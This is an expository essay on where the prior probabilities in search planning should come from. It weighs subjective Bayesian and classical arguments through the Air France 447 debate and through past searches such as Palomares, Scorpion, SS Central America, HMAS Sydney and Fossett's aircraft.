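A search director who accepts that every search plan implies a prior still has to decide where the prior's numbers should come from. Bayesians say that when data are sparse, some of the numbers have to come from judgment, and that analysts should write their judgments down as probabilities. Classical statisticians distrust numbers that aren't based on data. Statisticians debated the two views in 2014, when *Statistical Science* published Stone and colleagues' paper on the search for Air France 447 with a comment by Welsh and a reply by Stone.

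### The case from sparse data

Michael Goldstein argued in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis* (2006) that the subjective approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems. Searches for lost aircraft seem to be among them.

One reason is that the decision often can't wait. The batteries in Flight 447's beacons would last about 40 days, so spending a month on better estimates of the current would have used up most of the time in which anyone could hear them. Time mattered less for Metron's map, which BEA requested in July 2010 and published six months later, because the wreck was not going to move. But waiting longer would not have produced many more comparable accidents.

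A related argument is that a search concerns a unique event. The psychologist Ward Edwards applied it to submarine hunting long before Stone applied it to Flight 447. In *Judgmental Methods for Scoring ASW Exercises* (1973), Edwards wanted to score each decision in a naval exercise by the information it gave to either side. He wrote that relative frequencies are "not available for unique events", and that every event of realistic interest in anti-submarine warfare is unique. He therefore treated a probability as an "orderly opinion", one that obeys the rules of probability. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) similarly calls the subjective interpretation the valid one for the question of whether a particular horse will win a given race.

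Edwards's own method shows a gap in the argument. He would have liked to ask the commanders for their probabilities, but that needed more of their time than he could get, so he started from the convention that every possible bearing of the enemy ship was equally likely. With 18 bearings, the odds against any one of them were 17 to 1, so a report that made one bearing as likely as all the others together counted as a likelihood ratio of 17. Without frequencies, the prior must come from somewhere else, but it can come from a rule, as it did here, rather than from anyone's opinion, though such rules have their own drawbacks.

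A better argument is that much of what searchers know is not sample data. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, list seven kinds of outside information that enter a statistical analysis, including knowledge of measurement problems, of which outliers to treat as errors, and of what form a model should take. Only one of the seven, numerical information about the model's unknowns, is traditionally called "prior information".

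The search for Flight 447 involved a good deal of knowledge that nobody could turn into frequencies. The two beacons might have been close enough together for one impact to destroy both. Five days without debris seemed too long if the surface search was working as the tables predicted. An analyst who ignored these facts would still have made a judgment. Treating the beacons as independent would have meant assigning zero probability to the idea that their failures were linked, and using the detection tables unadjusted would have meant being certain that nothing had gone wrong with the surface search.

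Bayesians sometimes reassure critics that differences between priors disappear as data accumulate. Theorems establish this for people whose priors assign zero probability to the same events, but Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, points out that these theorems don't establish how quickly people will agree. In a search, agreement can be slow, and disagreement may even grow at first. The table gives an example in which two analysts assign prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to cell 1 of a two-cell search. A ship searches cell 1 repeatedly, each time with an independent detection probability of 0.8, and finds nothing.

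| Failed searches of cell 1 | Analyst who began at 0.9 | Analyst who began at 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The analysts nearly agree after three failed searches, but a searcher may be able to afford only one or two. The 2010 search for Flight 447 alone cost €12 million. With so few attempts, the choice of where to look still depends on the prior.

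### The classical objection

Ronald Fisher argued in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) that theorems about degrees of belief describe psychological tendencies and are useless for scientific purposes. David Cox and Deborah Mayo similarly held in 2010, in a passage that Sprenger quotes, that probability as personal belief is by its nature not aimed at extracting "evidence of a public and objective kind".

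Sprenger defends subjective Bayesianism, but first separates several meanings of objectivity that it seems to violate. Objectivity can mean that different people reach the same conclusion, whereas two Bayesians with different priors can send the same ship to different search cells. It can also mean that a standard procedure gives the same result no matter who carries it out, or that values and personal judgment stay out of the reasoning. The medical methodologist Lemuel Moyé warned that information too weak to count as evidence would "sneak in through the back door" as a prior.

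The concern about values is realistic when those paying for a search have a stake in its result. According to BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*, Airbus and Air France each agreed to contribute €1.5 million to continue the 2010 search, and the flight recorders might reflect badly on either company. This explains why an outsider would want to see the grounds for every number, though it doesn't mean that the companies influenced where the ships went.

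A related criticism is that Bayesians answer the wrong question, since they calculate what to believe when scientists need to know what the data show. This is more persuasive for a drug trial than for a search, because a medical journal can report the evidence and let readers draw their own conclusions, while a search director has to act on a conclusion.

Mayo, a philosopher who defends classical methods, applied the objection directly to sparse data. In her blog post *Big Bayes Stories?* (2014), written about the journal issue that contained the Air France paper, she said that classical statisticians wouldn't dare pretend it was good to fill gaps in fragmentary evidence with "subjective hunches". She also questioned the Bayesian practice of expressing every uncertainty as the same kind of number. This criticism is fair to the Air France calculation, which multiplied and averaged a scenario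 weight from a discussion, a detection probability from acoustics and a spread of distances from past accidents. A reader of the finished map cannot tell which of these sources determined the colour of a given area.

Others objected on practical grounds. In *Why Isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, Efron (1986) granted that Bayesian theory had philosophical advantages but argued that classical methods were easier to use, had a better claim to objectivity and let an analyst divide a large problem into parts. In a search, however, dividing the problem can leave out evidence. The oceanographers' calculation of the 95% rectangle, for example, made no use of the record of past accidents.

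Breiman (1997) was blunter in *No Bayesians in foxholes*, writing that "when big, real, tough problems need to be solved, there are no Bayesians". He proposed judging methods by how well they work on real data. His claim about Bayesians was already untrue of wreck searches, because Stone had advised the *Scorpion* search in 1968. Andrew Gelman said in a comment under Mayo's post that it was untrue of statistics generally. Bayesians also accused classical statisticians of being impractical. According to the blog post *The Efron transition?* (2017), Dennis Lindley answered Efron by calling one of his examples "typical of a sampling theorist's impractical discussions".

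For searches, the most important part of the classical objection is its demand for error rates that can be checked. Neyman and Pearson wanted rules that would seldom be wrong in the long run, whatever the truth in a single case. If an agency draws 95% zones, about one wreck in twenty should lie outside them. If a third of the wrecks do, the agency knows its method is faulty. An agency cannot check a probability for one wreck this way, but if it recorded its priors over many searches, it could check their calibration.

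BEA carried out a test of this kind after the 2010 search failed. On 3 June 2010, a French Navy aircraft dropped nine drifting buoys over the estimated crash area, at the same time of year as the accident. BEA wanted to learn about the currents and find out how accurate reverse-drift predictions could be. Eight of the buoys worked, and their tracks showed that the currents were turbulent and drift was very hard to predict. These tracks are better evidence of how reliable the oceanographers' rectangle was than the 95% figure attached to it.

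But measurements can mislead searchers too. On 6 May 2010, the French Navy announced that recordings its submarine *Émeraude* made in 2009 contained two signals that resembled those of the missing beacons. BEA interrupted its planned search and sent the ship south-west, where it covered about 300 km² between 7 and 12 May and found nothing. Further analysis disproved both detections, and the wreck was later found 40 nautical miles away.

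The searchers sent the ship there without using a prior, but one would have been useful. If the probability is spread evenly over the 40-nautical-mile circle, an area of 300 km² has a probability of about 0.017 of containing the wreck, or odds of 1 to 56. For that area to be more likely than not to hold the wreck, the recorded signals would have had to be more than 56 times as probable with a beacon there as without one. BEA later judged that there was a high risk of noise in the recordings. A search might still have been worthwhile at lower odds because the area was small, but the searchers could not tell from the recordings alone how far to trust them.

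### What Welsh asked and Stone answered

Welsh called the Air France analysis inspiring and thought a Bayesian approach was highly appropriate, but he found it hard to say why and questioned the usual reasons.

Welsh first rejected the argument from uniqueness, observing that the repetitions behind a classical probability are imaginary whether the event is rare or common. Mayo agreed and added that studying a unique event still draws on general questions and theories. Stone did not answer this point. Welsh seems right about what a probability means, because one can imagine a thousand flights like Flight 447 as easily as a thousand coin tosses. But somebody can actually toss the coin a thousand times to estimate the probability. Uniqueness is therefore a poor reason to call a frequency meaningless, though it is a better reason to say that nobody can measure it.

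Welsh also argued that the use of nine similar crashes made it hard to call the event unique. Stone replied that the map still required subjective probabilities, but he did not calculate how much an analyst could have inferred from the nine accidents.

Welsh next objected that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties that analysts include. Welsh asked about two inputs the team had fixed: the scenario weights and α, which controls how quickly the simulated errors in wind and current change. Stone acknowledged doubts about the drift scenario but did not say whether the team had varied either input.

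The question about α mattered more because α affected how far errors in the current could carry a body. Allowing for uncertainty about the weights would not have changed the prior.

Welsh also wondered whether the failed 2010 search differed from the successful one in technique or only in the information it used, and whether a Bayesian analysis of the oceanographers' own information would have given a different rectangle. Stone answered that the team had attempted such an analysis in its reverse-drift scenario, and that the oceanographers' rectangle lay in an area where that scenario's probability was very low.

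That comparison is informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the two groups used different sightings, estimates of the current and assumptions about errors. Neither side reported comparing the methods' maps using the same inputs.

Welsh's last criticism was that the users deserved the credit. If they had believed that the hydrophones had ruled out the area where the wreck lay, he wrote, the same method would have led them away from it. Stone accepted that Bayesian analysis needs careful use, but said that it was required for including the necessary judgments. He added that Coast Guard officers who are not experts in Bayesian analysis use SAROPS every day. This shows that people without special skill can run a well-built program, but not how much of the success in 2011 depended on the numbers that Metron's analysts chose for a case the program's designers had not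 foreseen.

Stone repeated that a joint distribution for the beacons would have been better, and added that if the beacons had worked, the hydrophones would very probably have detected them and nobody would have called for a Bayesian analysis.

### How much the nine accidents contributed

Simple arithmetic can test the claim that the map could not have done without subjective probabilities. The uniform scenario has a density of

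1 / (π × 40²) = 0.00020 per square nautical mile

everywhere in the 40-nautical-mile circle. At the wreck's position, which BEA puts about 6.5 nautical miles from the centre, the accident scenario, with its standard deviation of 8 nautical miles, has a density of

1 / (2π × 8²) × e^(−6.5² / (2 × 8²)) = 0.00179 per square nautical mile

which is nine times as high. The ratio at any distance r, in nautical miles, is 12.5 × e^(−r²/128). It falls from 12.5 at the centre to 1 at 18 nautical miles, beyond which the accident scenario gives less probability per square mile than the uniform one.

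The team chose the bell shape and its width, but the result depends only moderately on the width. A standard deviation of 4 nautical miles would give a ratio of 13, and one of 12 would give a ratio of 5. Any reasonable curve fitted to the nine distances would have favoured the place where the wreck lay, so much of the result came from frequency data.

An analyst could even have used the nine accidents without choosing a curve. Suppose Flight 447 was like a random tenth member of the same group, and its emergency began at the last known position. Each of the ten aircraft is then equally likely to have flown the farthest, so there is a 9 in 10 chance that Flight 447 came down no farther away than the farthest of the other nine. All nine had come down within 20 nautical miles, so a circle of that radius around the last known position has at least a 90% chance of containing the wreck, in the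 classical sense of repeated draws of ten accidents. Classical statisticians call such a circle a prediction region, and it needs no prior.

The prediction region covers about 4,300 km², a quarter of the full circle. The team's subjective map, an equal mixture of the uniform and accident scenarios, put a probability of only 0.60 there, less than the objective record supported.

The silence of the beacons counts against the inner circle, but it would not have overturned this result. Take the 90% as the circle's initial probability, and suppose that the hydrophones had covered all of it with the team's detection probability of 0.77. After they detected nothing, its probability would be

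0.9 × 0.23 / (0.9 × 0.23 + 0.1) = 0.67

With the team's lowest figure for the detection probability, 0.72, the probability that the wreck was in the inner circle would also be 0.72. With their highest figure, 0.92, it would be 0.42. Both results are well above the 0.25 that would apply if all areas were equally probable.

All of this assumes that Flight 447 belonged with the nine accidents, and no frequency could establish that. BEA and its Russian counterpart had some reason to pick accidents in which a crew lost control, because the maintenance messages Flight 447 sent in its last minutes, 24 in all, showed that its speed measurements disagreed. But a crew can lose its speed readings and fly on for a while, and a list of aircraft that had done so would have given a much wider spread of distances.

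An analyst who saw only an even chance that Flight 447 belonged with the nine accidents, and who otherwise favoured no area, would have given the inner circle a starting probability of about 0.58. After the hydrophones had covered the circle and detected nothing, that probability would have fallen to 0.24, slightly less than the circle's share of the area. The difference between 0.67 and 0.24 therefore comes from one judgment about which accidents were comparable.

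The judgment turned out to be sound. When investigators read the flight recorders, they found that ice had blocked the speed sensors and that the aircraft had stalled and fallen into the sea. But the recorders were in the wreck, so nobody could have checked the judgment before the search. As Welsh argued, the nine accidents made the event much less unique than the paper claimed, but Stone was right that they did not remove the need for judgment.

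### Whether classical statistics has no framework

Stone and his colleagues were wrong to claim in their original paper that classical statistics has no formalism for deciding where to search. Wald's decision theory is one, and it produces a minimax plan for any search with a known detection function. In his reply to Welsh, Stone claimed instead that classical statistics has no framework for carrying subjective judgments through to the map. This is true almost by definition, because classical statisticians refuse to treat such judgments as probabilities. The real issue is how much of the calculation they could have done by other means.

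Classical statisticians can combine measurements. Schweder and Hjort (2002), in *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, concede that Bayesian learning has had "no parallel" in the classical tradition, and they propose one in which an analyst summarizes past data in a likelihood and multiplies it by the likelihood of the new data, without introducing a prior.

Suppose one drift calculation puts a wreck 20 miles north of a reference point with a standard error of 10 miles, and an independent calculation puts it 8 miles north with a standard error of 5 miles. If the errors are normally distributed, multiplying the likelihoods gives an estimate of 10.4 miles with a standard error of 4.5 miles, and a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 19.2 miles. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would get the same numbers, but would say there is a 95% probability that the wreck lies within that interval.

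Schweder and Hjort also recommend reporting a *confidence distribution*, which shows all the confidence intervals instead of only the 95% one. In the first drift calculation, the confidence that the wreck is no more than 30 miles north is 0.84. This resembles a posterior probability but describes how the method performs over repetitions. A confidence distribution is also harder to update than a posterior, because different kinds of data with different likelihoods can produce the same one. Later analysts therefore need to know how the data arose before they can add to it. Schweder and Hjort illustrate the method with an estimate of the number of bowhead whales off Alaska.

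Likelihoods could have accounted for the drifting bodies and the failed searches, because the probability of those observations depends on where the wreck lay. But the nine accidents are not measurements of Flight 447's position, so they are relevant only if that position is a random draw from the same population.

Classical statisticians do make such assumptions. A random-effects model in a study of schools, for example, treats each child's unknown ability as drawn from a distribution over children. Kadane (2020), a subjective Bayesian, says this amounts to putting a prior on each child, and asks why a statistician who accepts a prior there should refuse one elsewhere. A classical statistician can answer that the distribution can be estimated from the many children in the study. By that standard, nine accidents would support a rough prior for Flight 447, but no comparable data would support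 the 0.7 weight the team gave to the possibility that the surface search had been ineffective.

Classical statistics also has a method for deciding when to give up on a cell. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) compares several measures of evidence, including the fairly new e-value. An e-value is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis.

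The hypothesis is that the wreck is in cell 1, and a search would find it there with probability 0.8. The e-value is 0 if the search succeeds and 5 if it fails. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, as required. E-values from independent searches multiply, so a second failure raises the e-value to 25. A searcher who abandons a cell only when its e-value reaches 20 will abandon the cell that holds the wreck at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the searcher decides day by day whether to go on, as searchers usually do.

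The e-value requires no prior, but it depends on the detection function, which was the weak point in the search for Flight 447. With two working beacons and a probability of 0.9 of hearing each, the hydrophones would have missed a wreck within range only 1% of the time. Hearing nothing would then give an e-value of 100, enough to abandon the strip where the wreck lay. With the team's allowance for damaged beacons, the e-value is only 4.3, too low to abandon the strip. A classical searcher would have needed to doubt the beacons as much as the Bayesians did. That doubt could have had an objective basis if the survival rate came from records of past crashes, as one account of the figure states.

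E-values also can't be used to choose where a ship should search first, because every cell has an e-value of 1 before any search. Analysts could have used the classical methods to combine the measurements, draw a region from the accident record and track which areas had been cleared. They would have had trouble with inputs that had no supporting data, such as the discount on the surface search and the chance that whatever happened to one beacon also happened to the other. They could have run the calculation with several values of each input, but would have needed another way to choose among the results.

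### Attempts to move past the quarrel

Sprenger answers the charge of subjectivity by arguing that significance tests, the most common classical method, are open to the same charge. For example, in his 2011 experiments on whether people can sense future events, Daryl Bem tested only whether people guessed better than chance. His critics wanted a test that also counted unusually bad guessing as a departure from chance. This typically doubles the p-value, so 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The choice of test depends on which departures from chance seem plausible. The threshold also varies by field, since particle physicists require a departure of five standard deviations before they announce a major discovery.

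The oceanographers' rectangle is another example. The group compared crash positions from nine versions of its ocean-current estimates but used only seven to define the zone. BEA describes the other two as consistent with the rest but gives no rule for leaving them out. Such choices are hard to avoid, and a 95% confidence label doesn't show them.

Sprenger's reply is effective against anyone who thinks that classical methods are free of judgment. It does less to defend a particular prior, because the oceanographers' choices do not make Metron's figure of 0.7 any better supported. He also argues that Bayesian inference makes reasoning more transparent and easier to criticize, since the prior is stated openly.

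Gelman and Hennig would rather replace the word "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. An analysis can have all of these virtues at once. They also ask analysts to leave a "paper trail" from outside information to the final decision. In their view, an analyst's belief that a number is 2.5 is not enough reason to use it.

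The Air France analysis seems to meet these standards only in part. The nine accidents connect the map to observable events, the two maps gave BEA more than one view of the beacons, and the team published most of its numbers. But although the team explained why it doubted the surface search, it didn't explain why it put the chance that the search was ineffective at 0.7 rather than 0.5. Its two accounts also give different origins for the beacon survival figure, so readers can't tell where the figure came from. These criticisms are more specific than calling the analysis subjective, and the team could have addressed them without giving up its method.

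In *Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"*, Celeux, Jewson and colleagues (2017) agree that objectivity involves more than the choice of a prior. The discussions also express doubt that new terms will make the role of judgment clearer to everyday users, and a suspicion that the deeper problems in the foundations of statistics are beyond repair.

Kadane goes further and says attempts at a middle ground have failed because the two schools disagree about what is fixed and what is random. His example is Fisher's fiducial inference, an attempt to obtain a probability distribution for an unknown without a prior. If a measurement X has a bell-shaped error around the true value θ, then θ also seems to have a bell-shaped distribution around X. For a classical statistician, however, θ is fixed and only X is random. Schweder and Hjort think Fisher's idea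 can be saved if the result measures confidence instead of probability. That makes it acceptable to classical statisticians, but a search planner who wants to add up chances across cells still needs probabilities.

Many statisticians use both approaches. Wasserman (2008), in *Why isn't Everyone a Bayesian?*, found Bayesian techniques in fields from medicine to ecology, but judged that classical thinking still dominated statistics itself. More recently, *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) argues that an honest subjective Bayesian will fail in some problems with very many unknowns where classical procedures do well. This is a serious objection to subjective priors as a universal method, but it has little force against a prior on the position of a wreck, which has only two coordinates. It might apply to a model of the currents with thousands of unknown speeds.

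According to the same paper, Thomas Bayes was not a subjective Bayesian. The uniform prior in his essay described the physical set-up of an ideal experiment, so it was as exact as the rest of the model and could be interpreted in terms of frequencies. The nearest equivalent in a search is a prior taken from past accidents, provided that the new case belongs to the same class.

*No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals* (2026) grants that subjective Bayesian methods give people a rational way to decide based on their own beliefs, but notes that people with different priors need not think the decision wise. Rule-based priors, priors estimated from data and priors tuned to give correct error rates are more practical, but they generally lose this justification. Sets of priors keep it, but the calculations are no easier.

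Whose prior to use is a practical question when one group calculates the map and another pays for the ships. Metron had discussed the scenario weights with BEA, so the agency that had to act on the map had some part in the judgments behind it. Anyone else who doubts the weight of 0.35 for the accident scenario can substitute another and check whether the ship would still start at the centre.

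## Searches from 1966 to 2008 that used judged probabilities

Defenders of judged probabilities often point to objects that searchers found using them. In his 2017 talk, Stone listed the searches for the submarine *Scorpion*, the steamship *Central America*, the adventurer Steve Fossett's aircraft and Air France 447 as successful applications. The searches for a hydrogen bomb and an Australian warship belong with these four. In most of these cases, the searchers also had luck or evidence that did not come from the probability map.

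### The hydrogen bomb off Palomares

On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker 31,000 feet above the Spanish coast, near the village of Palomares. Searchers found three of the bombs on land within hours. After a week without finding the fourth, they concluded it had fallen into the sea. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Pentagon telephoned John Craven, a civilian scientist who ran the US Navy's deep submersible programme, on 22 January. Craven assembled mathematicians, submariners and salvage experts, who worked out scenarios for the loss and combined them using "Las Vegas-style betting techniques".

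Bets can turn experts' hunches into numerical weights. Suppose each expert divides 100 chips among the scenarios. An expert who puts 30 chips on the scenario in which the bomb's parachute opened gives it a weight of 0.3. Averaging the experts' weights gives a linear pool. But the chips measure belief only if experts divide them in proportion to how likely they think each scenario is. If every scenario pays the same return, an expert who wants the highest expected winnings should put all 100 chips on the most likely one.

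The group concluded that the bomb probably lay in a deep ravine, far from where the aircraft's wreckage had hit the water. President Lyndon Johnson was furious and demanded a second opinion. A new panel checked the reasoning without any further evidence about the bomb, and judged Craven's procedure sound and his conclusion as valid as any other.

A witness, the fisherman Francisco Simó y Orts, said he had seen a crew member parachute into the sea just after the collision. Officials dismissed his report once they had accounted for the whole crew. They took it more seriously when it turned out to fit Craven's map, because the bomb had a parachute too and Orts could have mistaken it for an airman.

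The crewed submersible *Alvin* started diving in the last week of February to inspect objects that ships had detected with sonar. On 1 March its crew saw a long furrow on a steep underwater slope, but they had to surface before reaching its end, and they took 12 days to find it again. On 15 March they found the bomb, wrapped in its parachute, at a depth of 2,550 feet.

The map's contribution is hard to determine because the map agreed with the fisherman. Suppose the map gave the area around his position a probability of 0.3, and his report was five times as likely if the bomb had fallen there as if it had not. The report would raise the probability to 0.68. If the map had given the area only 0.02, the same report would have raised it to 0.09. A map can therefore make a doubtful witness's report worth following up, which is roughly what the Institute's history describes. But this calculation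 is valid only if Craven's team left the sighting out of its scenarios. Two minesweepers had investigated the sighting on 21 January, the day before Craven's telephone call, so the team may have known about it. If the map already reflected the sighting, the calculation partly counts the same evidence twice.

### The submarine *Scorpion*

More of the numbers are available for the *Scorpion*, an American nuclear submarine that sank in the Atlantic in May 1968. Richardson and Stone (1971), in *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion*, explain that the prior came from a Monte Carlo simulation of nine scenarios, each with a "credibility weight", and that the scenarios and weights were "postulated by others". According to CIMSEC's *Searching for Lost Submarines*, investigators asked experienced submarine commanders to propose hypotheses, which scientists turned into a probability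 distribution. The judgments about how a submarine might sink therefore came from people who had commanded one, but the analysts who published the result were not the people best able to defend the weights.

During the *Scorpion* search, analysts on the scene kept a running measure of progress. For each cell they calculated a local effectiveness probability, the chance that the searching done so far would have found the wreck if it was there. They averaged these figures, weighted by the prior, to get a search effectiveness probability. This calculation applies the basic search equation to the searching already done. The Navy had used the same measure in the hydrogen bomb search, and *Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975) plots it for a search area called Alfa I. The *Scorpion* analysts also used the local figures to update the map after each unsuccessful stretch of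 searching and to recommend where to search next.

Like the cumulative probability of detection for Air France 447, the measure depends on both the prior and the search, so a high figure can result from good searching or from a prior that put too much probability on the areas searched.

Searchers found the *Scorpion* within 260 yards of the cell with the highest prior probability. Underwater microphones had recorded the sounds of the submarine's destruction, so nobody had to search its whole route across the ocean. Stone's slides give the final search area as 12 by 10 nautical miles. If the wreck had been equally likely to lie anywhere in that area, and the top cell was one nautical mile square, the chance of its lying in that cell or within 260 yards of it would have been about 1.3%. The probability map was much more accurate than a blind guess, though the sound recordings may partly explain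 where its peak lay.

### The steamship *Central America*

The SS *Central America* sank in almost 8,000 feet of water off the Carolinas during a hurricane in September 1857, with about 425 people and a cargo of gold. In 1985 a company led by the engineer Tommy Thompson hired Stone to work out where the wreck might be. In *Search for the SS Central America*, Stone (1992) describes his methods as partly historical, statistical and analytic, and partly subjective.

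Stone explained the evidence in The Naked Scientist's *How to Find a Sunken Ship of Gold* (2017). The steamer's captain had shouted his position to a passing ship at about six in the evening, two hours before the sinking. Other ships had also seen the steamer, and there was a recorded position for the ship that picked up survivors at about eight the next morning. Stone built scenarios from this information and combined their maps into a weighted mixture, as his team later did for Air France 447.

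Experts supplied many of the inputs by telephone. *Ship of Gold in the Deep Blue Sea*, by Kinder, recounts that a former Coast Guard officer said readings with instruments of the period would be off by no more than four nautical miles. A specialist at the University of Miami advised on currents, and a meteorologist modelled how a hurricane would change them. Thompson kept asking Stone what would happen if an assumption was wrong, for example if the wind had blown at 110 knots instead of 78. These questions amounted to an informal sensitivity analysis, done before the ship sailed, while there was still time to improve the weakest inputs.

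The finished map divided the sea into two-mile squares, and the most likely square had a probability of 7.3%. Outside's *The Billion Dollar Boat* gives the mapped area as 1,400 square miles, or 350 squares, so the highest probability was about 25 times the average of 0.29%.

In the summer of 1986 the sonar specialist Mike Williamson planned tow lines through the most probable cells. At a corner where four cells met, the sonar showed what looked like a sidewheel steamer, and Williamson wanted to break off the broad survey to examine it. The crew took a closer look, but Thompson then insisted on covering every cell with a probability above zero, including those near the edges at 0.1% to 0.8%. The sonar recorded the *Central America* on these last runs, according to *Outside*, but the technicians took it for rock or drifts of sand.

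The crew hurried back in 1987 because of rumours about rivals and found that the promising target was a different ship. In Evans (2026), *Treasure Talk with Bob Evans, Episode 12.2*, the geologist Bob Evans recalls spending four months of that year at sea on the wrong wrecks. Over the following winter, further analysis of the sonar records made the supposed rocks look more interesting. Evans fixed their position by working out how far the sonar had trailed behind the ship, using another object that the sonar had imaged from two directions. On 11 September 1988 the first camera run over the site passed above a huge paddle wheel.

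Together, the accounts by Kinder and Outside suggest that the wreck lay in a cell to which Stone's map gave at most 0.8%. That is less than three times the map's average, and may be below it. For Air France 447, an equal mixture of the uniform and accident scenarios gave the wreck's position about five times the density that a uniform map would have. A low figure for the true cell does not prove that Stone's map was badly calibrated, since a hundred cells at 0.4% together hold 40% of the probability. But Thompson's search succeeded because the mapped area was large enough to include the wreck and he covered nearly all of it, while the ranking of the cells helped much less.

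The ranking may even have delayed the discovery. If two sonar targets look equally like a steamer, but one is in a cell with a probability of 7% and the other in a cell with 0.5%, Bayes' rule makes the first 14 times as likely to be the wreck. A routine update would then have made matters worse by counting the run over the true wreck as a failed search. With a detection probability of 0.9, that would have cut the cell's probability to about a tenth of what it had been. The sonar had detected the wreck, but the searchers had not recognized it. A realistic detection function has to allow for both detection and recognition.

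In *Revisiting the SS Central America search*, Stone (2010) reviews how he made the map and criticizes the analysis in light of information that emerged after his 1992 article.

### HMAS *Sydney* and the survivors' reports

The Australian cruiser *Sydney* and the German raider *Kormoran* sank each other off Western Australia in November 1941. Nobody on the *Sydney* survived, but more than 300 Germans did, and their interrogators collected dozens of statements about where the battle happened. Many of the statements were vague and some contradicted others, which led some Australians to suspect that the survivors had agreed to lie.

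The psychologists Kim Kirsner and John Dunn treated the statements as a problem in memory. Most sailors never see their ship's position on a chart but hear it from somebody else, and the number changes a little with each retelling. Kirsner and Dunn found that the scatter in the reports resembled the scatter in experiments on retelling, which gave them reason to think that most of the men were repeating something true. They then looked for the position that best fitted the reports and the other evidence. The analyst has to judge how many independent sources lie behind such statements, because thirty men repeating what one officer told them provide little more evidence than the officer alone.

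Their predicted position for the *Kormoran* was about 5 km from where searchers found it in March 2008. The searchers found the *Sydney* a few days later, about 11 nautical miles from the German wreck. The prediction was impressive given the poor evidence, but the search did not depend on it alone. Its leader, the wreck hunter David Mearns, relied heavily on the account of the *Kormoran*'s captain, who had given the position as 26° south, 111° east, about 7 nautical miles from the wreck. A search area of reasonable size around either the predicted position or the captain's would have contained the wreck, so the discovery does not show that analysing all the reports worked better than trusting the best-placed witness.

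### Steve Fossett's aircraft

Fossett took off alone in a small aircraft in Nevada on 3 September 2007 and did not return. Several government agencies and private groups searched intensively, then gave up. *Applying optimal search theory to inland SAR* (Keller, 2010) describes an independent attempt to use search theory to direct the effort. Keller, a colleague of Stone's at Metron, used field data from various sources to construct several scenarios and a prior for the crash site. She then assessed the completed searches and calculated a posterior to guide later searches.

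A hiker's chance find led to the wreck in the mountains of eastern California about a year after the loss. Stone nevertheless lists this case among the successful applications. Keller's work shows that analysts can apply the method to a search on land in which many separate groups have looked in many places. It doesn't show that the map helped find the wreck, since the hiker wasn't following it.

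### Choosing cases because they worked

The paper on Air France 447 raised the same problem of selection. It appeared in a special issue of *Statistical Science* whose editors wanted real examples in which "a non-Bayesian solution would have failed or produced suboptimal results". Hand (2014), in *Wonderful Examples, but Let's not Close Our Eyes*, admired the papers and accepted that Bayesian methods are powerful, but objected to the selection rule. The authors had chosen which stories to tell, and the editors had kept those that met the rule, so the collection would have looked much the same whether the methods usually succeed or only sometimes do. Hand compared this to a party rally, where candidates speak to people who already support them. A scientist testing a theory should give it hard problems.

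Hand added that testing the Neyman–Pearson method of hypothesis testing on problems it was never designed for cannot expose a weakness in it. Choosing where to send a ship is arguably such a problem. Hand also warned that when evidence is fragmentary, selection can easily go unnoticed. The battle off Western Australia is a clear example, since every survivor's report came from the German side.

Girolami (2014), in *Contribution by M. A. Girolami*, was less cautious than others in the issue. He held that only the Bayesian framework is appropriate for inference in science and public policy, and cited cell biologists who had embraced it after knowing statistics only as a source of p-values. This directly contradicts Hand's view that statisticians should choose a method to suit the problem, but it does not address the point about selection.

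Readers offered better replies under Mayo's post *Big Bayes Stories?*, which supported Hand. One commenter argued that the issue had at least given critics six concrete analyses to attack. Mayo answered that the authors should have done the criticizing themselves, and suggested an issue on the most serious flaws in Bayesian applications. Mayo saw little value in Hand's other idea, a matching collection of problems that only classical methods could solve, because Bayesians could always reproduce a solution once they had seen it. Gelman thought the papers were partly a response to older attacks such as Breiman's.

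Gelman's reading gives the best defence of the collection, which is that a few chosen examples are enough to refute a claim that something can't be done. The searches can be defended in the same way. Craven's group agreed on weights for a kind of accident that none of its members had investigated before, and the *Scorpion* analysts kept a map up to date at sea with the computers of 1968. The reports also show where judgment enters a search, from weighting scenarios to reading a sonar chart. The search for the *Central America* shows that reading the chart can matter most.

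A second kind of selection affects the success rates of searches, and it would remain even if editors published everything. If 100 wrecks each had a worthless map of 100 cells, so that each wreck was equally likely to be in any cell, ships that thoroughly searched the 20 cells ranked highest on each map would find about 20 of the wrecks. All of these would lie in highly ranked cells, because the ships looked nowhere else. Finding an object in an area the map ranks highly is therefore weak evidence for the map.

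Two kinds of result are more informative. One is a find close to the map's highest-probability cell, as with the *Scorpion*. If the map were worthless, finds would be spread evenly over the cells searched, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless many similar searches went unreported. The other is a find that the map did not bring about. The position of Fossett's aircraft was a fairer test of Keller's map than a wreck found by following it, because the map had no influence on where the hiker walked.

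None of these cases can show what would have happened with another method. Welsh observed that nobody can fairly redo an unsuccessful search with the benefit of hindsight. At Palomares, a planner with no probability map could have started from the fisherman's position. Thompson's decision to survey every cell with a probability above zero was close to a minimax plan, although he applied it within a boundary set by Stone's map.

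An agency that filed its maps before each search could check their calibration afterwards, but only for objects that were found. The maps for objects that were never found are the most likely to have been wrong, and they cannot be checked because the objects' locations are unknown.

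## The search for Malaysia Airlines flight 370

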